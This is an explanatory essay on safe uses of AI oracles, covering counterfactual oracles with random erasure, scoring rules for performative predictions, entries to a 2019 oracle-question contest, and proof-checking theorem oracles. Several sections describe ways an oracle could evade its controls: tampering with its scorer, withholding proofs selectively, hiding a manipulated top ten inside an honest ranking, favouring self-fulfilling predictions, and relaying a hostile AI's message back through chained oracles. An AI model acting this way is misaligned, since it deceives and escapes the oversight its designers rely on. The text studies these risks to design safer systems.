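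*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) names two joint winners for this design. One asks where to find evidence of the most serious crime in progress or being planned. A computer can generate its list by combining map coordinates with places to look, such as a basement or a browser history. The other gives the oracle a plan for building a safe AI and a list of open questions and possible failures, and asks which would be most useful to think about. People have to write that list. If the oracle chooses a broad enough entry, it may lead them to a flaw that nobody had written down, but they have to find the flaw themselves.

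## The counterfactual oracle: asking only what can be scored unread

A multiple-choice oracle is safe only while its list of answers stays short. The counterfactual oracle, the other design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, sets no limit on the length of an answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke begin with an oracle that people switch off after each response, before anyone reads the answer. This oracle has no incentive to manipulate its readers, but also none to give them useful answers. The counterfactual oracle adds an incentive to be useful by rewarding accuracy in the rare cases when nobody will read the answer.

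### How an unread answer earns a reward

Someone asks about a quantity *F*, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer, *o*. A random draw then decides what happens to it. Usually the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and people read the answer only afterwards. Occasionally the draw produces an erasure, and people never see the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits three months, looks up the price and rewards the oracle according to how close it came. The reward is

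$$R = I_E \cdot S(F, o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and *S* is the score.

An answer that people read scores 0 regardless of its content, so the oracle has an incentive to be accurate only because it cannot predict whether people will read its answer. If it knew that people would read a particular answer, it would gain nothing by getting that answer right.

The score also has to encourage an honest estimate. A proper scoring rule is one whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of *F*. Squared error with a minus sign in front is an example:

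$$\mathbb{E}\left[-(F-o)^2\right] = -\mathrm{Var}(F) - \left(\mathbb{E}(F)-o\right)^2$$

The oracle's answer does not affect the variance, so the oracle can improve only the second term, and it does best by answering *o* = E(*F*). Suppose a new drug has a 60 per cent chance of earning nothing and a 40 per cent chance of earning £100 million. Its expected earnings are £40 million. An oracle that answers 40 loses 2,400 points on average, compared with 2,500 for answering 50 and 4,000 for answering 0. Other scores that look sensible lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between answer and outcome, the oracle would lose 40 points on average for answering 0 and 48 for answering 40, so it would report that the drug will earn nothing.

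Since the counterfactual oracle's score counts only after an erasure, its expected reward is P(*E*) × E[*S*(*F*, *o*) | *E*]. The probability of an erasure is fixed, so it does not change which answer is best. After an erasure nobody has read *o*, so *o* cannot affect *F*. The best answer is therefore E(*F* | *E*), the expected value of *F* when nobody reads the prediction.

### Twenty-six fictional companies

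Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the prediction is erased, company number *i* makes a profit of 26 − *i*, so the profits run from 25 down to 0. If investors and customers read the prediction, the profit becomes 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the prediction. So if the oracle predicts 6 for a company that would have earned 6, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

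They plotted two error curves against the number of erased episodes, which were the only ones the network learned from. The error in erased episodes fell to zero, but the error for predictions that people read did not, because the network was still predicting what would happen if nobody read them. Under the rule for profits, a perfect counterfactual prediction falls short of the published company's profit by 30 per cent of what the profit would have been if nobody had read the prediction. The mean squared error for read predictions should therefore be about 19 if all 26 companies come up equally often.

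A reader who knew the rule might try to correct the prediction before publishing it. For the company that would have earned 6, the results would be:

| Published prediction | Actual profit |
|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 |

The only prediction that comes true after people read it is 10.5, so an oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions could get a perfect score by announcing it. The right figure is 6 for an investor who keeps the answer private and trades too little to move the market.

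Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, suggests having the oracle predict the same thing with and without assuming its answer will be erased unread, because the difference shows how far its prediction could shift the outcome. He also finds the counterfactual answer easier to interpret because it describes what would have happened if nobody had seen it. A self-confirming prediction could be almost anything unless people understand the situation very well.

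*Contest* concedes that a counterfactual answer "might not even mean anything real to us", since it is about a world we do not live in. How much this matters depends on the question. Tomorrow's weather is the same whether or not anyone reads the forecast. A health department that asks how many cholera cases to expect next month may even prefer a forecast that assumes no one reads it, because the department wants to know what will happen if it does nothing. A counterfactual answer is much less useful to a central bank that wants to know whether publishing the forecast will calm depositors.

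### Rewarding predictions that people read

A simpler design would score every prediction against what happens. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes a forecast does not affect the thing it predicts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) drop that assumption in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, and call a prediction a fixed point if it is still accurate after people have read it.

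In their example, a newspaper's AI announces a probability *p* that a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability then becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

This has fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The newspaper could announce any of the three and be right, but depositors would much prefer 10 per cent.

A proper scoring rule does not lead the AI to choose it. The quadratic score is twice the probability the forecaster assigned to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all its probabilities. Announcing a 10 per cent chance of a run scores 0.82 on average, as does announcing 90 per cent. Announcing that a run is certain raises the true probability to 94.6 per cent and scores 0.892 on average, the highest of any announcement. The highest-scoring forecast therefore helps to cause the run and still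 overstates how likely it is.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a best-scoring forecast that avoids probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 is almost never a fixed point. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common. If there are only two outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, designers can choose a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as they like. This is not possible with three or more outcomes, so the remedy would limit people to yes-or-no questions. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also works with two outcomes and finds a simple class of scoring rules that removes the reward for manipulation in his model.

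Even accurate predictions would not be enough. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives examples in which predictions shape events and match the resulting probabilities exactly, yet explain none of the variation in outcomes, so checking the forecaster's record would reveal no problem.

Two other proposals try to remove the forecaster's freedom to choose. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) puts several predictors in a zero-sum competition. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), written with the help of an AI assistant, has the oracle return a set of self-consistent answers instead of picking one. If reading the answer makes no difference to the outcome, the set shrinks to the usual single estimate. For the bank, an even-handed set would have to include 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The newspaper would learn from this that its announcement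 affects the outcome, but not what will happen.

Erasure avoids these difficulties because the oracle is scored only on predictions that nobody has read. Erasure works with any proper scoring rule and any number of outcomes, but it limits which questions people can ask.

### Questions that can be scored

The quality of the answers people read depends on how well the automatic system scores the answers they don't read. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require a question to be specified fully enough for the system to judge the answer correctly. For example, "What will the company be worth?" has to become a question about the closing price of its shares on a named exchange on a named day, with a rule for what happens if another company buys it first.

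Asking the oracle whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. Suppose a hospital asks about 200 treatments a year, and each question has a 1 per cent chance of erasure. The hospital must then run an average of two trials a year, on randomly selected treatments, and can read the other 198 answers without a trial. This works well if the hospital runs the trials as promised. If the oracle predicts that the hospital will cancel expensive trials, the highest-scoring answer will describe whatever the system records when there is no trial.

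People can help establish the outcome, as long as they do not see the oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a post that describes the design in machine-learning terms, notes that people may read the question and produce the correct answer themselves. Only the comparison between that answer and the oracle's has to be automatic. Some questions that seemed impossible to score can therefore be used. A machine cannot measure whether a company was right to close its factory, but it can record what share of a panel thinks so, and the oracle can predict that share. The panel has to meet only when the oracle's answer has been erased. Because the oracle predicts the panel's verdict, it will also predict any mistakes the panel makes.

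Because the answer can be any length, people can ask many questions in one episode and add up the scores. They also don't need to supply a list of possible answers. Suppose they ask which company will make the largest profit, and the oracle replies with a name and the probability that the name is correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a family of scoring rules under which the oracle does best to name the most likely company and report its probability honestly. Under one of these rules, the expected score is the square of the probability, so the oracle can expect 0.25 for naming a company with a 50 per cent chance and 0.09 for one with a 30 per cent chance. Several contest entries asked for whole texts, and the best of them, according to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, asked what humans would have achieved if they had done the work.

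Long answers also help when choosing among a million AI safety projects. In the counterfactual version in *Contest*, people fund two random projects for a year, but only after an erasure. If the oracle named a single project, the random pair would include it in only two of every million erasures on average. If it gave an estimate for every project, any pair could test its answer. This design requires a random pair only once in every hundred questions, while the multiple-choice oracle required a random rival every time.

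### The price of an erasure

An erasure leaves people without the answer they wanted, so they will be tempted to ask again, which Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid. If a second oracle gets the same question and people read its reply, the first oracle's best answer will take that reply into account. The first oracle then predicts a world in which only its own answer was erased, but people wanted a prediction for a world that neither answer influenced. In an example in *Contest* about Google's share price, the programmers promise not to ask any oracle the same question for a month after an erasure.

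A reader of *Oracle paper* suggested making the oracle assume that people will ignore all its later answers too, so that asking again would be harmless. Armstrong replied that *n* erasures in a row have a probability of ε^*n*, where ε is the chance of one. If ε is 1 per cent, three in a row happen one time in a million, and the oracle would be predicting the behaviour of people who had been repeatedly frustrated. He preferred to make erasures rarer.

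Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, doubt that people would keep to the rule and expect them to ask an erased question again in different words. Answers to related questions can also give information away. For instance, even if an oracle's forecast of a bank's profit stays hidden, investors might read its forecast of the bank's share price, and that could affect the profit.

Rare erasures also make learning slow. Armstrong and O'Rourke say only that the probability of erasure should be small. At 1 per cent, it takes about 100 questions to get one scored answer. A team that can write five good questions a week would wait about 20 weeks, on average, for an answer to be selected for scoring, and then longer for the event itself. Collecting 500 scores, the interval between markers on the curves in the company experiment, would take the team about 190 years. The questioner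 is therefore the bottleneck, at least while the oracle is learning.

Asking in batches does not change the ratio, since an erasure that scores 50 answers also withholds those 50 answers from people. Raising the probability of erasure to 10 per cent means only ten questions are needed per score, but people then lose a tenth of the answers. They could train the oracle on historical data first and use erasures only to keep it up to date, which would require far fewer questions.

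Historical data has a different weakness, which is that the oracle's predictions didn't influence any of the events in it. Rubi and Johannes point out that an honest forecaster and one that picks the most convenient self-fulfilling prediction would perform equally well on such data, so training could produce either. Erasures help because they are drawn at random after the oracle answers. As the post on random selection explains, any question may turn out to be a training question, so the questions the oracle learns from can't differ noticeably from those whose answers people read.

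### What the training may produce

The reward of 0 for answers that people read can mislead a learning algorithm. With squared error, 0 is the highest possible score, so if the algorithm treated those episodes as ordinary results, 99 out of 100 answers would look perfect, whatever they said. The company experiment avoids this by giving the network feedback only after an erasure.

As with the multiple-choice oracle, training may also produce a system with goals that extend beyond the current episode. In the discussion under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, one participant imagined an algorithm that scrambles a model whenever it fails and leaves it alone whenever it succeeds. After a long time, this would leave a model that succeeds in episode after episode, possibly by arranging to be asked easier questions. Others replied that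 the usual training methods have no such mechanism. One of them still thought that a system with longer-term goals might emerge, because such systems could be easier for training to find.

Another objection was that the oracle might tamper with the computer that scores its answers. Nobody reads an erased answer, but a computer still stores it and calculates its error. A system whose goal is an accurate answer behaves the same as one whose goal is a low recorded error until one of them finds a way to tamper with the computer. A scorer that only subtracts one number from another offers few openings for tampering. A scorer that compares long texts would be harder to secure, so a cautious team would still prefer questions with numerical answers, even though answers may be any length.

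Rubi and Johannes conclude that the safest oracle would ignore the effects of its predictions. They think training is unlikely to produce such an oracle by default, and they do not know how to make that more likely.

### When several oracles answer

Erasing one oracle's answer does not stop people from reading other oracles' answers. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices on the assumption that nobody will see its own answer but that people will read the other's. Each answer therefore depends on the other, and the two are consistent only at a fixed point.

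Suppose two oracles predict the profit of the fictional company that would have earned 6, and whichever prediction people read affects that profit as before. If one oracle predicts 6, the other should predict 7.8. The first should then predict 8.88, the second about 9.53, and so on towards 10.5. The oracles therefore approach the self-fulfilling prediction that the design was meant to avoid, without either needing to aim for it.

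The laboratories could prevent this by using the same random draw, so that both answers are withheld together. Competitors would then have to share their questions, or at least their timing, and both go without an answer. Alternatively, the oracles could predict a world in which no oracle exists or can exist. Rubi and Johannes say nobody knows how to train for this. Such a world might also differ too much from ours for its policies to be useful.

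In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent design that doesn't use erasures. They credit an earlier counterfactual proposal as an inspiration, but they train their predictor on a fixed collection of statements, each labeled as an observation or as a claim somebody made. The effects of the predictor's own answers never enter its training, so it has, in their terms, no stake in what its predictions bring about. They argue that this training will rarely produce a dangerous predictor, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in the training rewards them.

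This would enlarge the question set considerably. People could ask for the probability of any statement that is true or false, such as "this drug caused the patient's liver damage", even if no future measurement will settle it. But they would lose the regular test that erasures provide. The safety result depends on assumptions about how training behaves, and the paper sets out requirements for labelling the statements but doesn't give a finished method. The approach also aims at the best estimate from the available data, which may still be wrong.

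### Forecasting questions as a ready supply

Forecasting websites already collect questions in roughly the form a counterfactual oracle needs. On Metaculus, people predict public events, and each question has a deadline and written rules for deciding the outcome. One entry in *Contest* proposed giving the oracle every Metaculus question due to be settled before some date. The oracle would reply with a list of question numbers and predictions. After an erasure, its reward would be the Metaculus points those predictions would have earned.

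The website's users and staff phrase the questions and decide the outcomes, so the oracle's owners would no longer have to. Learning could still be slow. If the owners submitted one batch a month and made a single draw for the whole batch, a 1 per cent chance of erasure would mean an average wait of 100 months, or more than eight years, for the first score. Separate draws for 1,000 questions would give about ten scores a month, but people might then read a forecast of who will win an election while the forecast of the winner's first budget remained hidden.

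A computer can write simple forecasting questions itself. For example, it could ask whether each of 1,000 companies' shares will close above each of ten prices on the last day of each month, which makes 120,000 questions a year. If 1 per cent of the answers were erased unread and scored, that would provide about 1,200 scored answers a year. People's own questions would need the same chance of erasure. If the oracle knew that only the computer's questions could be scored, it would have no incentive to answer the others well. Practice on share prices may also do little to improve its forecasts of famines or court cases.

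A program could generate more varied questions from the news, such as whether a strike will end by Friday or whether a minister will resign this month. This could keep a counterfactual oracle supplied with things to predict, though the questions would be limited to events that journalists had already noticed.

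## The 2019 contest for good questions to ask an oracle

In 2019 Armstrong announced *Contest*, which offered LessWrong readers $1,000 for questions that were both safe and useful to put to either the counterfactual oracle or the low-bandwidth oracle. Their replies are an informal test of how hard such questions are to write.

### The rules and the entries

Armstrong offered 350 dollars for the best question for each design and set aside the other 300 mainly for interesting ideas that did not quite work. People could enter as often as they liked until the end of August.

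The contest's organizer told entrants that keeping the oracle safe meant people could no longer ask it whatever they liked or hold a long discussion to clarify what they meant. After seeing some of the answers, he also required each entry to state how long the episode lasts and how to calculate the outcome. Someone or something therefore has to be able to estimate the outcome before the episode ends.

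In one of his sample entries, he asks a low-bandwidth oracle which of his friends will surprise him most in the next fortnight. This requires only a list of his friends as the possible answers and his own judgment, after two weeks, of who surprised him most. He does not define surprise, and hopes the exercise will help him work out what he means by the word.

Between 45 and 50 comments contain proposals, with 75 to 90 questions in total, depending on how one counts variants. The questions fall roughly into the groups below, though some would fit in two.

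| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what people would write or decide | 10 | The best forum posts of the coming months |
| Forecast an event | 7 | Whether an earthquake will strike an area |
| Choose from a list people wrote | 6 | The course of action with the best consequences |
| Search a list that exists or that a computer can make | 6 | The most overlooked comment on a forum |
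| Produce something a computer can test | 10 | A program that predicts how long a mouse will live |
| No workable score | 35–40 | "What is good?" |

The rest mostly suggest ways of combining oracles or checking one against another.

### Asking for work people have not done yet

The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested asking the counterfactual oracle to predict the best posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, over some future period. If the oracle's answer is erased before anyone reads it, the forum's members write and vote on their own posts, and a program measures how closely the answer resembles the highest-voted ones. Otherwise, researchers can immediately read roughly what they would have spent months writing.

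The person asking this question only has to choose a group of writers and a period, not name a problem. The forum's members will notice problems, phrase them and write about them, and the oracle predicts the result. An erasure also creates hardly any extra work, since the members would have written and voted anyway.

People would get research sooner. Suppose they ask every week for the best posts of the next three months. Once the members have read one answer, their next posts will build on it, so the next answer will contain more advanced research. In the ideal case, 52 answers would provide 13 years of research in one year. But the members would have to absorb three months of research every week, so reading would probably become the bottleneck.

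Wei Dai's entry, "Plagiarize the future", extended the idea to newspapers, journals and other publications. Dai noted that the oracle has no reason to predict a disaster that would disable it or its scoring system, because it would never receive the reward. People who read a predicted newspaper for next month that reports no disaster might therefore feel safer than they should.

This approach can also make a vague question usable. A newcomer wanted to ask an oracle how it would find out how important coffee is to the US economy. Another reader suggested asking the counterfactual oracle for an essay on the subject. If the oracle's essay was erased, an expert would write the best essay possible, and the oracle's reward would depend on how similar its essay was to the expert's. The reader added that this would produce only human-level answers.

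### Choosing an action, a comment or an experiment

In "Consequentialist", another of Wei Dai's entries, people list possible courses of action and the low-bandwidth oracle picks the one with the best consequences. They carry it out, and after an agreed period a group of judges rates how well it went. Wei Dai remarked that this more or less covers all his other low-bandwidth entries. It is this general because it leaves the hard parts unspecified, including the list of actions, the period and the judges' standards.

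Another entrant filled in those blanks for a country with privately run prisons. The oracle picks the company whose prisoners will do the least harm by reoffending. The score covers prisoners released in the first four years but is calculated at the end of the eighth, so that even the last of them has had time to reoffend. The list of companies already exists, and court records supply most of the data. But somebody has to decide how many burglaries are as bad as one assault, and five such questions asked one after another would take 40 years.

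"Overlooked Comment" gets its score much faster. It asks for the most underrated comment on LessWrong, so the candidates already exist. Judges read the oracle's pick alongside a few random comments, without knowing which is which, and say how many forum points each deserves. The reward is the judges' average for the oracle's pick minus its actual points. The judges could finish in an afternoon, but the question can only recover ideas that somebody has already written down.

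The entries that search computer-generated lists require more human work after the oracle answers. In "Pre-Crime 2", the entry about finding evidence of serious crimes, investigators search the place the oracle names, and if they find enough evidence, they carry out a more thorough search of the people implicated. Someone then has to rate how serious the discovery is, as in "Bug Finder".

One entrant proposed having the oracle rank a million experiments by how much practical knowledge each would bring. A program picks three at random, people run them, and independent experts rank the results. The oracle earns a reward only if it ranked the three in the same order. The program then reveals the oracle's top ten, in random order, and deletes the rest of the ranking. People could run the three experiments before switching the oracle on, in case it would otherwise predict that they might not be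 run.

An oracle with hidden aims could exploit this method by ranking 999,990 experiments honestly and filling the top ten with whatever suited it. This would barely lower its expected reward, because the three random experiments include one of the top ten only about 3 times in 100,000. Choosing ten experiments from a million also conveys about 178 bits, compared with 20 for choosing one, so the entry gives up much of the protection of a short answer. The method also requires someone to describe a million experiments.

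### Answers a computer can test

About ten questions ask for something that a computer can test without human judges. In one, researchers have already treated 100 mice for cancer and recorded how long each lived. The counterfactual oracle has to write a program that estimates a mouse's survival from a plain description of the animal, its cancer and its treatment. After an erasure, a computer can test the program immediately. Shorter programs also score higher, which stops the oracle from submitting a copy of itself.

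Another reader observed that the counterfactual oracle could work on any problem whose solutions a computer can evaluate, such as protein folding. Giammona proposed asking it for a machine-checked proof of an important theorem.

A reward that is easy to measure can still encourage the wrong answers. One low-bandwidth entry gives the oracle a list of elements and compounds and asks for a recipe with up to seven ingredients. People use the recipe to create a new material and auction the rights to it, and the oracle's reward rises with the price. A reader replied that, to raise the price, the oracle should invent something obviously very dangerous, because governments would then bid against each other to keep it from their rivals.

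### Why entries failed

The most common fault was the lack of a workable score. About half of the questions with this fault came from two comments that listed many questions, so it is fairer to count comments, about a quarter of which had it.

One entrant proposed asking for the most likely solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. Possible answers are easy to list, but nobody knows how to tell which is right before an episode ends. The entrant expected a lie to fit the evidence less and less well over time, though this could take centuries.

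The same entrant proposed asking what the first self-replicating molecule on Earth was, and thought a laboratory could easily verify the answer. A laboratory could show that a molecule copies itself, but not that it was the first on Earth to do so. A workable but different question would be "Which molecule from this list will copy itself in our laboratory within a year?"

For other questions, people would need to know the answer before they could score the oracle's. One reader pointed out that to reward an oracle for a good definition of "good", people must already have one. Another entrant wanted to ask whether to release an AI that its makers believed to be safe, but again there was no obvious way to reward a correct verdict.

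Armstrong referred entrants four times to his added requirement that every question have an automated way of checking the answer. In *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs*, Armstrong (2019) reminded them of it and said that some people had clearly misunderstood the designs. The requirement is stricter than the low-bandwidth design needs, since Armstrong's own question about his friends relies on his opinion.

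Even a question with a clear score can miss what people want to know. One entrant had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research project, which asked whether two countries would sign a peace treaty. Most forecasters doubted that there would be lasting peace, so they gave a treaty a low probability. The countries signed one that broke down two days later, and the forecasters were scored as wrong. The entrant saw that vaguer wording would not solve this, because if the question is whether a country will be "safe" in the asker's own sense, the oracle has to predict the asker's future opinion.

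Organisers of forecasting contests face the same problem. *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, a call for questions about 2026, rejects "Will Congress do a good job?" and prefers to ask whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40 per cent on 1 December, though it suggests improving that question too. The previous year's contest had more than 4,500 forecasters but only 33 questions.

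Many entrants in the oracle contest lacked a rule for judging answers, and writing that rule is part of formulating a question. They had much less trouble finding broad problems. One comment contains twelve questions, including which global risk people neglect and how to win the contest. The contest provides little evidence about how scarce judging is, because there was no oracle and so no answers to judge.

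Computers can now write some questions from the news, as they did for the benchmark in *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Hui Dai and colleagues, 2025). This method would not help anyone decide which of two research projects is better.

### Who won

Armstrong announced the winners in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* in June 2020. Wei Dai won the counterfactual prize, which any one of several of his entries would have earned. He also shared the low-bandwidth prize, for "Pre-Crime 2", with the user William_S, who entered "Plan Criticism". Armstrong wrote that the best counterfactual entries used the oracle "to automate or hasten difficult human work". People would get the results sooner, but the results would still depend on which problems people would have chosen to work on.

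Of the remaining 300 dollars, 200 went to people who found faults. A user called cousin_it received 150 for finding a flaw in the use of counterfactual oracles, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano received 50 for criticising an entry by Evan Hubinger. Hubinger also received 50, for a plan to answer questions using subquestions. Two others received 25 each, one for a list of issues to consider when questioning an oracle and the other for an idea about measuring how predictable history was. Armstrong called the history idea fascinating but did not know how to make it work precisely.

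These results are weak evidence about how hard it is to write good questions. The entrants were a few dozen volunteers from one online forum, and a single judge chose the winners without an oracle to test the questions on. Wei Dai wrote about ten of the entries and won in both categories, which suggests that some people are better at this than others, but one person's success can't show how rare the skill is. Doctors or engineers might have thought of better questions in their own fields.

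Entrants also didn't know how capable they should assume the oracle would be. When Wei Dai asked, Armstrong replied only that he expected a trade-off between how much an entry assumed and how much good it could do.

Christiano's deeper objection was that a trained oracle may pursue something other than its reward, so he wanted arguments about which systems training would select rather than about incentives. Wei Dai took this as a criticism of the contest, which seemed to ask entrants to reason from incentives. A winning question could therefore still be unsafe to put to a real oracle.

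### Messages from a hostile AI

The flaw that cousin_it found affects the most successful type of counterfactual question. He had suggested that if the oracle's answer was erased, people should wait a week and then write the most useful message they could to their past selves. The oracle would predict that message, which might contain scientific results or the location of a disaster. Nobody would have to decide in advance what to ask about.

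But if a hostile AI takes over during that week in the world where the answer is erased, it could write the message itself. An accurate oracle would predict the hostile message, and people would read it in a world where that AI did not yet exist. The message might persuade them to build the AI sooner.

Several oracles could pass such a message further back. If one oracle predicts June from May and another predicts May from April, a hostile AI in June could affect what people read in May, and so what the other oracle predicts in April. cousin_it argued that with enough overlapping predictions, a message could travel back decades. He concluded that people should not use counterfactual oracles that give long answers.

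Wei Dai thought this was too categorical, since using such oracles might still be the best option in some circumstances. He also pointed out that the hostile AI would have to spend effort in its own world to gain influence in another, where the erasure never happened. Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent would do this.

The scoring rule also affects whether an oracle does better by predicting honestly or by helping a hostile AI. Suppose such an AI has a 1 per cent chance of taking over, and would reward a helpful oracle by writing exactly the text it predicted. If the score measures similarity and an honest prediction of human writing typically scores 0.3 out of 1, honesty averages about 0.30 and helping the AI about 0.01. If only an exact match counts, an honest prediction of a long text might succeed once in a million attempts, so helping the AI becomes by far the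 better choice.

One way to break the chain is to stop using all oracles for as long as the erased prediction would have covered, so that the hostile AI has no later oracle through which to send its message. For the weekly questions about forum posts, with a 1 per cent chance of erasure, this would mean stopping for three months about once every two years and losing roughly a tenth of oracle time. cousin_it suggested that insurance could compensate the oracle's clients. He considered the pause a big improvement, but it does not stop a hostile AI that arises within the period of a single prediction, and it requires everyone who owns an oracle to stop at once.

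For the forum posts, one reply suggested predicting a private forum inside a safety research team, where an AI would find it harder to plant a text. Another entrant proposed that nobody read the predicted messages. A computer would sample a hundred of them and answer a simple question, such as how many sound panicked, with random noise added to the answer. If changing one message can make any answer at most 1 per cent more likely, ten hostile messages can make it at most about 10 per cent more likely, since 1.01¹⁰ is 1.105. Wei Dai replied that this seemed to rule out many desirable uses of the oracle, including all his own entries.

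## The theorem oracle and the supply of open problems in mathematics

Many entries in the 2019 contest failed because nobody could say how to score the answer. Mathematicians have less trouble with this, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. They have also published lists of unsolved problems for more than a century, so mathematics is a good test of whether people run short of questions once answers are easy to check.

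### One bit from a proof checker

Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* develops an oracle for theorems through an argument between two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice keeps adding restrictions, including a sealed chamber on the Moon and answers of only a few bits, and Bob keeps finding ways around them until he agrees that one design might work.

In that design, people write a theorem in the language of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a set of axioms from which almost all of mathematics can be derived. The AI then searches for a proof. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a simple program can check it line by line. The program outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. People then destroy the checker with thermite, and nobody reads the proof.

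An oracle that answers yes or no can normally lie with either answer. The theorem oracle cannot get a false statement past the checker, as long as the axioms are sound and the checker has no bugs, but it can withhold a proof. A 1 is therefore reliable, but a 0 could mean that the statement is false, that the axioms cannot settle it, that the search ran out of time or that the oracle chose to withhold the proof. As with Yampolskiy's one-bit answers, choices to withhold proofs can add up over a series of questions.

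Bob then raises the objection from Arbital's entry on oracles that nobody can see how to save the world with such a system. Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. Bob replies that researchers at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, rarely know exactly which theorem they want to prove, because most of their work is thinking up the theorems. He says that if the oracle had always been available, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month.

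The objection is that Bob's field has almost no questions ready for the oracle. This is convincing for a field still working out its basic concepts, but much weaker for one with hundreds of precise conjectures, which Bob estimates might gain decades. When Alice proposes letting the oracle suggest theorems too, Bob replies that this would give it many more ways to influence what people build.

### Turning practical problems into theorems

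Some practical questions are already close to being theorems. A program and the rules of its programming language are both mathematical objects, so engineers can ask for a proof that the program never divides by zero. Proving that a car's brakes never release while the driver is pressing the pedal is harder, because engineers need equations for the pedal, the sensors and the hydraulics. The oracle can prove theorems about the equations, but people have to decide whether the equations describe the car. Nobody can write down adequate axioms for a question such as which drug will cure malaria.

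One bit can be enough when people only need to know that a danger exists. Suppose the theorem is that some program of fewer than a million characters can recover most keys of a particular cipher within a given number of steps. If the oracle answered 1, banks would know to replace the cipher, but the answer wouldn't show a thief how to break it.

AI systems have already produced results in this area. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic had spent $100,000 using its model Claude to search for cryptographic weaknesses, with prompts that asked for hard findings. People chose the target and decided what would count as a discovery.

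Whoever writes the formal statement can also get it wrong. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the writer leaves out "greater than 2", the statement is false, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians who read the disproof would notice the slip immediately, but users of the theorem oracle would learn only that a disproof exists and might conclude that Goldbach was wrong.

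### Sixty-eight problems from Erdős

The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, and in 2023 Thomas Bloom began to catalogue them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the total as 1,217, of which 652 were unsolved. Epoch AI, which measures progress in AI, asked Bloom to choose the problems he considered significant and difficult, and he picked 68.

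AI models had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, and the number of problems solved at least once rose to five. All the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total. Going by the costs Epoch AI lists, the successful ones accounted for less than $5,400 of this. The rest was spent on failed attempts, so it would have been very useful to know beforehand which problems the model could solve.

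The questions also took human work to prepare. A library maintained by Google DeepMind already contained Lean versions of 50 of the statements. Epoch AI used an automated system to translate the other 18, and according to its *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom checked that each translation matched the original problem. He had included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field, which a proof checker cannot judge.

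By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions. Many of these came from a single release by OpenAI.

### The release of 6 October

On that day OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, from a model it had not released to the public. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the success rate was roughly 9 per cent. The company chose the problems and, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out, has not disclosed which ones the model failed to solve. Mathematicians had left these problems open, and *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a prompt telling the model that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it".

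*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. It puts the share with a complete Lean proof at 42 per cent, or about 156, while Hindustan Times gives 127. OpenAI has been adding Lean proofs since the release, which may explain part of the difference. Four days after the release, when the paper was written, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had by then withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, a number Leech and his coauthors consider normal for research at this level.

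Some results also depend on others in the same release. One paper claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relied on two other new results that nobody had confirmed. If each of the three arguments independently had a 90 per cent chance of being right, the whole proof would have about a 73 per cent chance (0.9³).

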